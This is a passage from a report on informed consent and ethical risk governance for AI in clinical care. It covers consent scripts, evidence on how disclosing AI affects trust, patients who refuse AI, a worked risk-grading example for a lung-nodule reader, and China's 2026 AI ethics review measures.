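Li and colleagues propose a layered script that fits most of this into 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician first says, in one sentence, that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. She then spends 30 seconds on an "AI Fact Label", a plain-language summary of what the system is for, its main limitations and any groups for whom it works less well. Patients who want more detail can follow a code or link to a longer explanation. Finally, the clinician asks for a teach-back, in which the patient explains in her own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. The patient can choose a human-only review without penalty.

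The script is untested. Li and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual, present no new patient data and propose trying it first in one to three hospitals. They suggest a target of at least 80% of patients passing a three-question comprehension check.

Teach-back is the best-supported part. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review of consent methods in which all three spoken interventions that used teach-back or a similar test improved patients' comprehension. Those studies concerned ordinary medical information, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that teach-back would also help patients understand information about AI.

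The evidence for the label is weaker. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 participants (78.6%) said labels would be necessary if AI were used in their care. Others feared that labels would confuse people, as nutrition labels do, or oversimplify. Patients who want a label also may not understand it. Hospitals probably don't need to pay for a video. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomised trial of consent to a research study, 87.3% of people who read only text understood it well, and adding any of three kinds of video made no difference.

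Li and colleagues' opening sentence could describe almost any system, so it needs adapting to the case. For the woman with the cough, the radiographer might say the following, with the hospital's own facts in place of these invented ones:

> A computer program will check your X-ray for signs of lung cancer, and a radiologist, a specialist doctor, will decide what the report says. The radiologist looks at the X-ray first and then at anything the program has marked. Out of 100 people here who have lung cancer on their X-ray, the program misses about 12. Out of 100 people who don't, it marks something on about 7. It makes more mistakes in people who have had lung surgery. Your X-ray stays on the hospital's own computers, and the company that makes the program doesn't get a copy. If you'd rather have a radiologist read it without the program, you can tell me now or phone the number on this sheet.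 Your result will take about two days longer, and nothing else about your care will change. I want to check that I've explained this properly. Could you tell me in your own words what the program does and what it can get wrong?

This takes about 65 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. With the patient's answer, it takes more than 75 seconds if she hesitates and more than 90 if there is a misunderstanding. A hospital could move the figures and the explanation of data handling to the letter, so that the radiographer covers only the first sentence, the offer and the teach-back.

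### The cost in time

A 75-second conversation with each of 24 patients a day would take a doctor 30 minutes, the length of two 15-minute appointments. If only six of the patients need the conversation, the total falls to seven and a half minutes. A ten-second mention to each of the other 18 would add three minutes.

The saving depends on choosing the six well, and the seven questions in the previous section offer a better way to do that than instinct. Some clinicians in the New York study described below used a "gut feeling" to decide which patients wouldn't like an ambient scribe, and so made the choice for those patients.

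Receptionists and nurses can take over part of the work. They need a sheet with answers to common questions and the name of someone who can answer the rest. Otherwise, patients will be asked to sign without having their questions answered.

### What happened when New York patients heard more

The clearest evidence that wording affects whether patients agree comes from NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports on its pilot of ambient scribes in 2024, drawing on observations and interviews of 18 clinicians and a survey of 103 patients who reported having been to a visit with such a tool. When given a brief description, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to the tool's use, compared with 57 (55.3%) when given a longer one that covered the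 AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

More than a quarter of the patients therefore agreed only while they knew less. If a hospital uses the short version and reports high agreement, the result is partly due to how little it told patients.

The study was a qualitative evaluation of a quality improvement project, not a randomised trial, and the patients were reacting to sample wording in a survey. Because the longer version added several facts at once, the study can't show which one put people off. The company's role is a likely reason, since 59.2% of the patients did not want their data shared with the maker. The patients were also young, with an average age of 37, and four-fifths had at least a college degree.

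Refusals in practice can be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from the Kaiser Permanente system in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses of scribes, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation. The two results are compatible, because a patient who has seen a sign on the wall, and whose doctor is waiting to begin, has little information and some reason to stay silent. One of the New York doctors suggested that patients don't want to say no to their doctor face to face.

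For this reason, Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking for consent in two steps. The hospital explains the scribe before the visit, through the patient portal or at the front desk, and the clinician confirms the patient's answer before recording. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports a survey of about 55 people, in which 24 wanted to be asked every time and only six wanted to agree once for all future visits.

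The 55.3% figure should not be applied to software that reads scans. A scribe records what patients say, so they can protect themselves by saying less. Of the New York patients, 35.0% would censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. An image reader analyzes a scan the patient needed anyway, so her main concerns are errors and who makes the decision. A patient also loses less by refusing a scribe, because the doctor can type the notes, whereas a patient who refuses an image reader may lose a useful check.

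Patients' acceptance of diagnostic AI varied. Only 30.1% of the New York patients were comfortable with ambient AI that helped with diagnosis, compared with 63.1% for AI that wrote notes. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed 1,534 patients at a breast clinic. Of these, 61% accepted a radiologist and an AI tool reading their mammogram together, but 66.9% objected to AI as the only reader.

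### What disclosure does to trust

People tend to trust a doctor less when they learn that she uses AI, though the size of the effect varies a great deal with the wording. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed fictitious advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. Mentioning AI for diagnosis lowered the doctor's competence rating from 3.85 to 3.66 out of 5, and willingness to make an appointment from 3.61 to 3.16. Even mentioning AI for paperwork lowered the ratings.

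Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a much larger effect among 1,762 US adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, intention to see the doctor averaged 0.50 when the doctor's description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said she used AI moderately, and 0.63 when it said she used none. However, the description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI, and people may reasonably feel differently about a doctor who consults a general chatbot and one who uses a tested medical device.

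Familiarity may not solve the problem. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,030 US adults, again found that doctors who advertised their use of AI seemed less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it. The effect was stronger among people under 45, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirming.

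Disclosing the use of AI lowers patients' satisfaction only slightly when they can judge the result for themselves. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues sent sample replies to patients' questions to 1,455 people, most of them patients at Duke University's health system (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). Respondents preferred the AI-written replies. Telling them that AI wrote a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points out of 5 compared with saying nothing, and 78% were still satisfied.

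A third of respondents ranked "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first among five disclosures. A hospital shouldn't adopt this wording just because patients like it. It omits the words "artificial intelligence", and it overstates the doctor's role if a program wrote the draft and she approved it.

Most participants in these experiments judged fictional doctors from a few lines of text, and the experiments measured trust or satisfaction, not understanding. The results still suggest that saying only "we use AI" is the worst kind of disclosure, because it invites suspicion and gives the patient nothing to assess.

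Patients respond sensibly to more specific facts. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits where AI diagnosed a rash. They were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, training data that represented the US population added 11.9, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration added 11.1.

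One result was that telling people that developers had trained the AI on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing about the data. Perhaps they already assumed this, or didn't see what it meant for their own rash. A doctor who knows that a program is less accurate on dark skin should therefore tell a patient with dark skin exactly that, rather than leave her to infer it from a description of the data.

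A patient may also be right to trust a doctor less after hearing an accurate account of a poorly tested program, and the hospital learns something about the program from that reaction.

### What to record

The patient's record should let someone who wasn't in the room work out what she was told and what she decided. For the woman with the cough, a sufficient entry would be:

> Before the X-ray, I told the patient that the lung program (name, version 4.2) marks images and that the radiologist decides. I gave her information sheet 3, in English. She said in her own words that the program "can miss things". I offered her a reading without the program, but she agreed to its use. She asked whether the company gets the image, and I told her it does not. (Radiographer's name, date, time)

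Li and colleagues would include most of these items, along with the policy on how the hospital uses and keeps her data. The program's version matters because an update can change how it performs. The record also needs the version of the information sheet, since the hospital may have to find everyone who received a figure that later proved wrong.

The clinician should record how they used the output in a separate entry. Santangelo and colleagues want systems to record their recommendations and when clinicians overrode them, because investigators may otherwise be unable to reconstruct what caused an injury. The radiologist might note that she saw a shadow before looking at the program's mark and that the mark matched what she saw. If she dismissed a mark, one line giving her reason is enough.

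A hospital that records every background program in this way will make the important entries hard to find. In *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the record proportionate and noting consent and reasons where they apply to the decision. Their framework is also untested, but the advice suits a clinic with little time.

The combined entries show whether the consent process works. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how many patients opt out and how many ask for a human-only review, and checking patients' understanding by age, education and rural residence. If nobody on a ward has refused in a year, the patients may be content, or staff may never mention that they can refuse. Software that inserts "patient consented" into every note would make these two situations look the same in the records.

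### Children, incapacity and emergencies

Whoever has authority to decide on the patient's treatment should normally also answer any question about the AI used in it. Koliou and colleagues add that AI may help explain things to patients or their representatives but must not determine whether a patient has capacity or who may decide for that patient.

A parent usually decides for a young child, though staff should still explain the program in words the child can follow. Older children may be able to decide for themselves, depending on local law. Koliou and colleagues warn against treating a parent's permission, or a child's willingness to go along, as the child's own valid consent. A fifteen-year-old may not mind an ambient scribe recording the visit while her mother is in the room, then want to talk about contraception after her mother leaves. The doctor should then switch the scribe off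 or ask the girl again.

If an adult lacks capacity, the clinician must find out who has lawful authority to decide and what the patient is known to have wanted. Capacity can differ between decisions. A man with dementia who can't weigh up whether to have an operation may still be able to say he doesn't want a machine recording him, and staff can easily respect that.

In an emergency, doctors must still ask for consent from a patient who can decide, but the conversation can be shorter. One sentence is enough for a man with chest pain who is awake: "A program is helping us read your heart tracing, and I'm checking it myself." If he is unconscious and his wishes can't be established, UK professional guidance allows doctors to give treatment that is immediately necessary, and they should not delay it to explain the software.

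Li and colleagues propose documenting "deferred consent" in emergencies and completing it as early as possible. The term is misleading because a patient can't consent to something that has already happened. Afterward, the hospital can tell the patient about the program, answer questions, and ask for consent to any continuing use, such as further monitoring or keeping a recording.

### When the patient says no

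If a patient refuses, the clinician should first ask why, once and without pressure. A patient who worries about the software company may accept a program that keeps her data inside the hospital. Another may accept a recording of a routine check-up but not of a conversation about her marriage, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest allowing such partial agreement. If the patient still refuses, the next step depends on whether the hospital can provide the care another way.

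Patients who refuse AI can still receive care without it. If they refuse an ambient scribe, the doctor turns it off and types the notes. If they refuse an image reader, the hospital sends the scan to a radiologist who hasn't seen the program's marks. The hospital also tells the patient how long this will take.

Hospitals sometimes already have a human-only route that could serve patients who refuse AI. NHS breast screening normally uses two human readers, and AI could replace the second. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) found that the program it tested could not read 10.4% of mammograms at a service in Aberdeen because they fell outside its intended use. Kelly and colleagues likewise concluded that a human second reader would have to remain available. A service that must keep a human second reader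 for about one scan in ten can also use that reader for patients who refuse AI.

Few patients may refuse AI. In Aberdeen, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out, but AI was only added to the usual two readers, so the women who stayed in gave nothing up. Refusals could rise once AI replaces a reader. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a study of women's stated choices, found that predicted uptake among women who had been screened before was 5.3% lower when AI replaced one of the two readers than when it was added to both. If a service gives women no way to opt out of AI, some may refuse the mammogram altogether.

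Doctors should tell patients who refuse AI what they may lose. In Aberdeen, the AI program prompted a further look at scans that two readers had passed, and doctors found 11 more cancers among 10,889 women. Another 44 women came back for tests that found no cancer. A woman could reasonably have accepted or declined the program, since declining meant giving up about a one in 1,000 chance of having a missed cancer found and avoiding a four in 1,000 chance of a needless recall.

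If a patient objects to the program after it has already marked a dangerous-looking shadow, the doctor can arrange for someone else to do a fresh reading, but she can't responsibly decide not to tell the patient about the shadow.

**The AI is built into the scanner.** Some scanners use AI to construct the image, and staff may be unable to turn it off. The hospital should first ask the maker which AI functions can be disabled, because a program that labels tumours is often separate from the one that cleans up the image. If the function can't be disabled, the patient's choices are an older machine, another hospital, a different kind of test, or no scan. Staff should explain these choices plainly and tell the patient that the scanner uses AI, but should not ask for consent to the AI.

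**No specialist is available.** Li and colleagues point out that in some places AI may be the only diagnostic tool. Bracic and colleagues report that in the United States, for example, a technician can use an authorised program to diagnose diabetic eye disease without an eye doctor. A patient at a rural clinic who refuses the program needs a referral, and her refusal is only safe if the referral leads to an examination. The clinic should tell her how long the wait is and what could happen to her sight in the meantime, book the appointment before she leaves, and check later that she went. A remote specialist who reads the same photographs may shorten the wait. Staff would be punishing her for refusing if they moved her down the list or stopped seeing her for other problems, but not if the alternative is simply slower.

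### Forms that fail

Many hospitals have patients sign a general consent form on admission, which is a convenient but bad place to mention AI. Patients sign it along with terms about billing and visitors, often when they are ill, and one New York doctor admitted that people sometimes agree to forms without reading them. Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping consent to ambient scribes separate from the general form and asking patients to opt in.

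Blanket wording fails even if the patient reads it. "Your care team may use artificial intelligence and other technologies to support your care" covers an AI scribe, image-reading software and any system bought later, so the patient can't know what she is agreeing to. She also can't refuse one system without appearing to refuse them all. A better form names the system, describes its purpose in a sentence, and includes a box for "no" that staff act on.

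The worst consent forms are used to protect the hospital. A sentence such as "I understand that AI can make mistakes and accept responsibility for any resulting harm" shifts liability to the patient, as Zhang's scheme would, and is unfair for the same reasons. It may also be unenforceable. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from liability for negligence that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. Other courts may rule differently, but a patient who has to sign such a clause before treatment has reason to doubt everything else the hospital tells her about the software. The form should explain what the program can get wrong and leave out any promise not to sue.

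## Finding and grading the ethical risk points of a system

A patient can't inspect the software that her doctors use, so her consent rests partly on trust that someone at the hospital has inspected it. The *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) from the World Medical Association, an international body of national doctors' associations, allows "consent for governance" where patients can't realistically understand the technology. This means that they rely on justified trust in their doctors, hospitals and regulators. That trust is justified only if the hospital has looked for the ethical risk points, the steps at which the system could harm someone, and acted on them.

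### From a principle to a named person

An ethical risk framework turns general principles into tasks for particular people. It starts with a principle and lists the risk points where someone could breach it. Each risk point gets a grade, a control that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person who must make sure the control works.

A program that reads lung scans could violate the principle that AI should serve all patients fairly if its maker trained it on few people with scarred lungs. The hospital grades this risk point by asking how badly a patient could be hurt and whether anyone would notice in time. As a control, it plans to test the program on the hospital's past scans of such patients, and it names the radiologist who must finish the test before the program goes live. If the hospital doesn't name someone, the test may not get done, even if everyone agrees with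 the principle.

A hospital gains little by writing its own principles, because most guidelines share the same ones. Aiyi Zhang and Zhongguang Yu (2024) compared 30 guidelines from ten countries and international bodies and found seven common principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, privacy, responsibility, autonomy and putting people first.

Grading scales differ more. One Chinese guide that Zhang and Yu describe has five levels, from E0 for software without machine learning to E4 for prohibited systems, which break the law or ethical principles. Level E3 covers systems that directly affect safety or individual rights. The EU's AI Act has four levels and puts most AI medical devices in the second highest. The lung-scan program would probably be E3 under the Chinese guide, and it is high-risk under the EU's Act. These grades help a regulator decide how closely to examine a product.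 But each grade covers a whole system and doesn't show a radiologist what to fix, so the hospital also needs to grade each risk point.

A product's official category can be a poor guide to its risk. In *医疗领域大模型伦理风险识别、治理及前瞻研究* ("Ethical Risk Identification, Governance, and Foresight of Medical Foundation Models"), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose rating diagnostic support and treatment plans as high risk, software that pre-marks images as medium risk, and health advice to the public as low risk. The lung-scan program could be rated high or medium. The low rating for health advice is doubtful, because a patient may act on a chatbot's answer before any clinician has seen it.

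The person named beside a risk in a framework is responsible for keeping a control working and speaking up when it fails, but is not necessarily legally liable for the risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a doctor follows bad AI advice and misdiagnoses a patient, the maker should bear 40% of the responsibility and the doctor 60%. A fixed split ignores whether the doctor could have spotted the error.

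### The WHO, the WMA and the Chinese consensus

The World Health Organization (WHO) has six principles for AI in health, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022) also endorses. They are to protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

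The WHO's later guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, concerns large multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of content, such as text and images. It is closer to a working framework because it goes through a model's life stage by stage. For design and development, it sets out the risks, what developers can do about them, and what governments can contribute through laws and public investment. According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. A hospital still has to decide which employees will carry out the recommendations that apply to it.

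The WHO also considers harm to whole countries, which a hospital's own list would easily miss. AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'* gives the example of a model that summarises how to treat a disease for the health ministry of a low-income country, but describes an approach that suits only rich countries. Such a summary could be accurate in every sentence and still give useless advice.

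Under the WMA statement's "physician-in-the-loop" rule, a licensed physician must review all AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects care. The preamble fits awkwardly with this rule because it allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently as long as humans remain accountable. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI that prescribes autonomously could therefore cite the statement in support of either decision.

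Before a hospital uses a system, the WMA calls for evidence that it works in real conditions and an assessment of its ethical and health equity effects on that hospital's own patients. It also calls for systems to be more explainable as their clinical risk and autonomy increase, which is a form of grading, although the WMA statement doesn't include a scale.

The WMA statement places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment on the physician, but it also calls for accountability to be shared among makers, hospitals and others according to their roles. A hospital that notices only the first point will hold a doctor responsible for every risk, including the choice of training data, which she can't control. The statement is weakest on refusal. It says patients should be able to refuse AI "where feasible", and that where AI is too deeply built into the service, safeguards must keep their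 data anonymous and untraceable. Anonymity doesn't address a patient's objection to the use of AI in her diagnosis, and a hospital has to be able to trace a scan to the person it came from.

The WMA covers clinicians, whom other frameworks tend to leave out. Systems can record a doctor's keystrokes and prescribing, and the WMA forbids using such data to punish doctors or set unrealistic quotas. Hospital policies that still cite the WMA's 2019 statement need revising, because the association rescinded it in October 2025.

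The Chinese expert consensus, *生成式医学人工智能临床应用的伦理治理专家共识(2025年版)* ("Experts' consensus on the ethics of using generative medical AI in the clinic"; Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is the most practical of the three for a hospital. It groups its advice into prevention, control and remediation. China Science Daily's *生成式医学人工智能伦理治理须加强* ("Ethical governance of generative medical AI must be strengthened"; 2026) describes the steps. Before use, the hospital grades the risk by the patients, the task and the possible consequences, and tests the system locally. During use, clinicians review the output, and staff monitor the system and can stop it. If something goes wrong, the hospital uses a responsibility matrix (a table of who is responsible for what), incident reports, outside audits and compensation. The consensus also supports a right to refuse AI.

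The experts identified some of its risk points by considering patients who speak a dialect or find health information hard to follow, families who share in decisions, and local clinics with little computing power. Someone applying only a general principle of fairness would not think to check whether a chatbot understands a farmer's dialect.

The team surveyed 39 experts in medicine, ethics, AI, law and health management using a two-round Delphi survey. Experts in such a survey typically judge a list of proposals separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then judge again. This produced 28 recommendations in four groups: managing the core risks, fairness and fit with local conditions, supervision and accountability throughout a system's life, and AI's place in the doctor-patient relationship and in society.

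The researchers caution that the consensus rests mainly on ethical analysis and expert agreement. It is not evidence about what happens to patients, and it is not legally binding. Nobody yet knows whether hospitals that follow it have fewer injuries or less biased care. The experts' agreement still makes it a reasonable checklist, particularly for a hospital that has none.

The same team has begun turning the recommendations into tests in a project called GUARDIAN. The researchers wrote 53 difficult pediatric scenarios in Chinese and gave them to 12 generative AI systems. Eighteen experts, who didn't know which system had written which answer, rated all 636 answers. But the scenarios and marking standards came mostly from the consensus itself, so a high score shows that a system's answers agree with the consensus, not that children are safer. The test also leaves out recommendations that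 can't be checked from a single answer, such as those on how hospitals report incidents.

Other recent frameworks also follow the order in which a hospital does the work. *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* ("Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions"; Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides its advice on DeepSeek, a language model from China, into what to do before, during and after installation. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* (Hu and Jiang) proposes a risk-and-ethics matrix for such videos and recommends that hospitals use it within their existing review procedures. This is sensible because staff are more likely to follow a procedure they already use.

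### What physicians see as risky

A hospital that draws up its own list of risks may overlook some, so it helps to know what experts and doctors elsewhere have named. Aiyi Zhang, Jing Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, interviewed 36 experts in China, of whom 20 were clinicians, 11 specialised in ethics, three in digital information and two in law. Three researchers sorted 536 passages from the interviews into 15 types of risk, using the WHO's six principles as a reference, and then into five groups:

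- physical risks, such as diagnostic errors and improper treatment
- psychological risks, meaning anxiety among patients and doctors
- data and privacy risks
- social risks, including unfairness, loss of trust, unclear liability, threats to jobs, and loss of autonomy
- economic and sustainability risks, including cost, waste, pollution and energy use

The researchers coded 30 of the interviews first and held back six as a check, and those six added nothing new. But no patients took part, and patients might have named other risks.

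The team then surveyed 600 physicians in 19 provinces between June and August 2024, asking them to rate their agreement with 21 statements about risk on a five-point scale. The most widely shared concern was that commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights (76.0% agreed), followed by unclear responsibility when AI misdiagnoses (75.7%). Only 51.3% agreed that diagnostic errors by AI delay treatment, and 38.5% agreed that medical waste from AI harms the environment.

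Physicians with specialised AI training tended to see more risk than those with none. They rated the risk of misdiagnosis 0.23 points higher, unclear liability 0.29 points higher and loss of autonomy 0.43 points higher, after adjustment for other factors. Physicians whose hospitals had an ethics review procedure for AI also saw more risk of misdiagnosis (0.36 points) and unclear liability (0.39 points). Those unfamiliar with medical AI saw less risk of misdiagnosis and damage to trust, but slightly more risk of unclear liability.

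Training may teach doctors to notice problems, but worried doctors may also seek out training, and hospitals that have had trouble with AI may be more likely to set up reviews. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. If a hospital's staff report more concerns after a course, its software hasn't necessarily got worse.

Some of the results are weak. The researchers recruited through cooperating hospitals, WeChat groups and colleagues' invitations, so the sample doesn't represent all Chinese physicians. The article's text compares hospitals that have a review procedure with hospitals that don't, but the comparison group in its table is physicians who didn't know whether their hospital had one. The article also reports that physicians with 15 years' service or less scored 2.7 points higher on misdiagnosis than longer-serving ones, a difference too implausibly large on a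 one-to-five scale to be reliable.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure perceived risk rather than harm. A physician can agree that selling patient data infringes rights without believing that her hospital sells any. More physicians agreed about unclear liability than about delayed treatment, but this doesn't show that liability problems are more common or do more damage. Physicians may think more about a risk that falls on them. Measuring harm requires counting missed cancers, needless biopsies or leaked records, as well as the patients who could have been affected.

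Incident lists come a little closer to measuring harm, but they don't give a rate either. Zhang and colleagues cite an international count of 6,926 AI incidents in 2024, 360 of them in health care. Nobody knows how many others went unreported, or how many patients the systems handled safely. A hospital should therefore use surveys and incident lists to find risk points it has missed, and its own tests to grade them.

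### Eight stages at which harm can begin

The surest way to avoid gaps is to follow the system from the first idea to the day the hospital switches it off.

1. Purpose. The maker may build the program to predict the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues recount the case of a US program that used the future cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had faced barriers to care and so had cost less, and the program rated their needs too low. A hospital can also take a sound program and use it for a job it was not built to do.
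2. Data. The maker may collect records unlawfully or from too narrow a group of patients. In 2015 the company DeepMind obtained patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital group, for a kidney-injury alert. The UK's data protection regulator later found that patients had not been properly told.
3. Training. A program learns from its examples, including any mistakes in them. The finished model can also leak information, because attackers may be able to work out from its responses whether a particular patient's record was among the examples.
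4. Validation. The maker may test the program on patients or scanners unlike the hospital's, or publish only an average that hides a poor result for one group.
5. Installation. The program may behave differently on the hospital's own equipment. The mammogram program that Kelly and colleagues studied did so at two London services. Results may also go to an inbox that nobody reads.
6. Use. Clinicians may fall into automation bias, or stop paying attention after too many false alarms. Students may come to depend on the program.
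7. Updating. A new version can make different mistakes from the old one. Performance can also worsen without any update, as patients and medical practice change, which the WMA calls drift.
8. Withdrawal. A hospital may lose a program suddenly and find that its staff are out of practice. The WMA wants written procedures for working without AI and regular training to keep skills fresh. If the hospital withdraws a program because it missed disease, it also has to decide whose scans to read again.

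One harm can have risk points at several stages. For example, flaws in the training data may lead a program to miss cancer in patients with scarred lungs, and validation may not reveal the problem before the program is used on patients. The hospital can't change the training data, but it can test the program on its own patients, so its main control belongs at validation.

### A worked example: a lung-nodule reader

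Suppose a hospital plans to buy a program that marks possible cancers among lung nodules, the small spots that often appear on chest CT scans and are mostly harmless. A radiologist will read every scan alongside the program's marks. The maker reports a sensitivity of 92%, meaning the program marks 92 of every 100 cancers, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90 of every 100 people without cancer unmarked. These figures are invented.

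Of the next 1,000 patients, 20 have lung cancer and 980 don't. The program finds about 18 of the cancers (92% of 20) and misses about two. It also raises 98 false alarms (10% of 980).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program marks the scan | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Program marks nothing | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 patients whose scans the program marks, about 16%, have cancer. A doctor who tells one of these patients that "the program is 92% accurate and it has found something" would badly mislead her, because she is still much more likely not to have cancer. An unmarked scan is more reassuring, since only about two of the 884 patients who receive one have cancer.

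These proportions depend on who has the scan. If the hospital later used the program on healthier people, with five cancers per 1,000, it would find four or five of those cancers and raise almost 100 false alarms. Only about 4% of alarms would be right, even with the same software, so a new purpose needs a new assessment.

Suppose that sensitivity is only 80% in people with lungs scarred by tuberculosis. Among 20 cancers in this group, the program finds 16 and misses four, twice as many as it missed in the first 1,000 patients. The maker's figure of 92% can be correct without showing this lower sensitivity. If one in five of the cancers in its study came from people with scarred lungs, a sensitivity of 95% in everyone else would give 92% overall.

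The gap is also hard to detect. A hospital that sees four misses among 20 cancers can't be sure that the program works less well for this group, because a program with a true sensitivity of 92% would miss four or more out of 20 about 7% of the time by chance. Liu and colleagues propose that makers submit a bias report covering at least 300 real cases. If those were ordinary patients like the 1,000 here, they would include only about six cancers, far too few to compare groups. Such comparisons need many cancers, which may mean pooling scans from several hospitals.

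### Grading the reader

The hospital could grade each risk point as high, medium or low. A risk point is high if it could cause serious harm and the hospital either would not reliably catch the problem in time or does not know whether it would. It is medium if a tested check would usually catch a serious problem, or if the harm is moderate but frequent. It is low if the harm is minor and easy to correct. Grading unknowns as high prevents a hospital from lowering its grades by not testing.

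| Stage | Risk point | Grade | Control | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Doctors treat an unmarked scan as proof that there is no cancer | High | A radiologist reads every scan in full | Head of radiology |
| Data | The maker keeps patients' scans for its own use | Medium | A contract that forbids it, and checks on what leaves the hospital | Data protection officer |
| Training | The program learned from radiologists' opinions and repeats their misses | Medium | Ask the maker how many cancers a biopsy or later scans confirmed | Radiologist in charge of AI |
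| Validation | The program misses more cancers in scarred lungs | High | Test it on enough local and pooled scans, and read these patients' scans unaided until then | Radiologist in charge of AI |
| Installation | The hospital's scanners change the number of alarms | Medium | Run it without showing doctors the results, and compare | Imaging systems manager |
| Use | False alarms lead to needless scans and biopsies | Medium | A radiologist confirms each mark before anyone orders a test | Head of the lung clinic |
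| Updating | A new version misses different cancers | High | No automatic updates; repeat the tests first | Imaging systems manager |
| Withdrawal | Doctors can't compare new scans with the program's old measurements | Low | Keep the original images and measure them again | Head of radiology |

The grades are judgments made before the controls are in place, and a careful colleague might change some of them. False alarms, for example, are graded medium because they are frequent but a radiologist can dismiss most of them in a minute or two. If the hospital sent every patient with an alarm straight to biopsy, the grade would be high, because a lung biopsy can collapse the lung. The low grade for withdrawal depends on the hospital having kept the original images. A real register would also list a person's name and a deadline beside each job title.

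Many organisations would now add up the grades, counting three points for high, two for medium and one for low. The reader would score 18 out of 24, an average of 2.25, which rounds to "medium" and hides three high risks. If the hospital improved the contract and the installation enough to make both low, the average would fall to 2.0, but the program would miss as many cancers in scarred lungs as before.

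A score that multiplies likelihood by severity has a similar fault. If each is rated from one to five, a constant but trivial nuisance scores five, the same as a very rare death. A single number also doesn't show who is harmed. In this example, most patients might gain from an extra check on their scans, while most of the misses occur in people with scarred lungs, who may be poorer and already in worse health.

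The hospital could instead give the whole system the grade of its riskiest point. That is safer than an average, but almost every program that reads scans would be graded high, as almost all are under EU law, so the grade would no longer help anyone choose between products. The highest grade is more useful for deciding when to start using the program, which should stay off while any risk point remains high. For other decisions, the committee that reviews the system needs to see the whole table.

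In this example, the hospital could follow the rule and still use the program for some patients. Once it has dealt with the other two high risks, it could start with patients whose lungs are not scarred and have radiologists read the remaining scans unaided. If a patient with scarred lungs asks why the program isn't used on her scan, staff can tell her that nobody has yet shown that it works as well for people like her.

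## Reviewing a system before it is used

A hospital that has listed and graded its risk points still needs someone with the authority to stop the project. An ethics review gives that authority to a committee, which can approve a system, require changes or refuse it. China has had national rules for ethics reviews of AI since March 2026. US hospitals design their own procedures using voluntary guidance, and Taiwan's health ministry offers a checklist.

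### An approval under China's measures

Ten Chinese government departments issued the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法(试行)* ("Trial Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology") on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the August 2025 draft, which differs from the final version. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the final version, with one slip noted below.

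The measures cover AI research, development and similar activities in China that may endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They clearly apply to a hospital that trains an AI system on its own scans to detect lung nodules, but probably not to one that buys a finished system and only uses it, since that hospital isn't doing research or development. However, the phrase "and other activities" could be read to include it.

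Suppose a radiologist at a Chinese hospital wants to build such a reader. As head of the project, she applies to her hospital's AI ethics committee. If the hospital has no committee, or its committee can't handle the review, she applies to a service centre, an outside review body that provincial authorities or ministries can set up. The draft required a committee only where an organisation had the means to run one. The final text instead refers to a general 2023 rule that requires organisations in fields such as medicine and AI to have a committee if their research is ethically sensitive.

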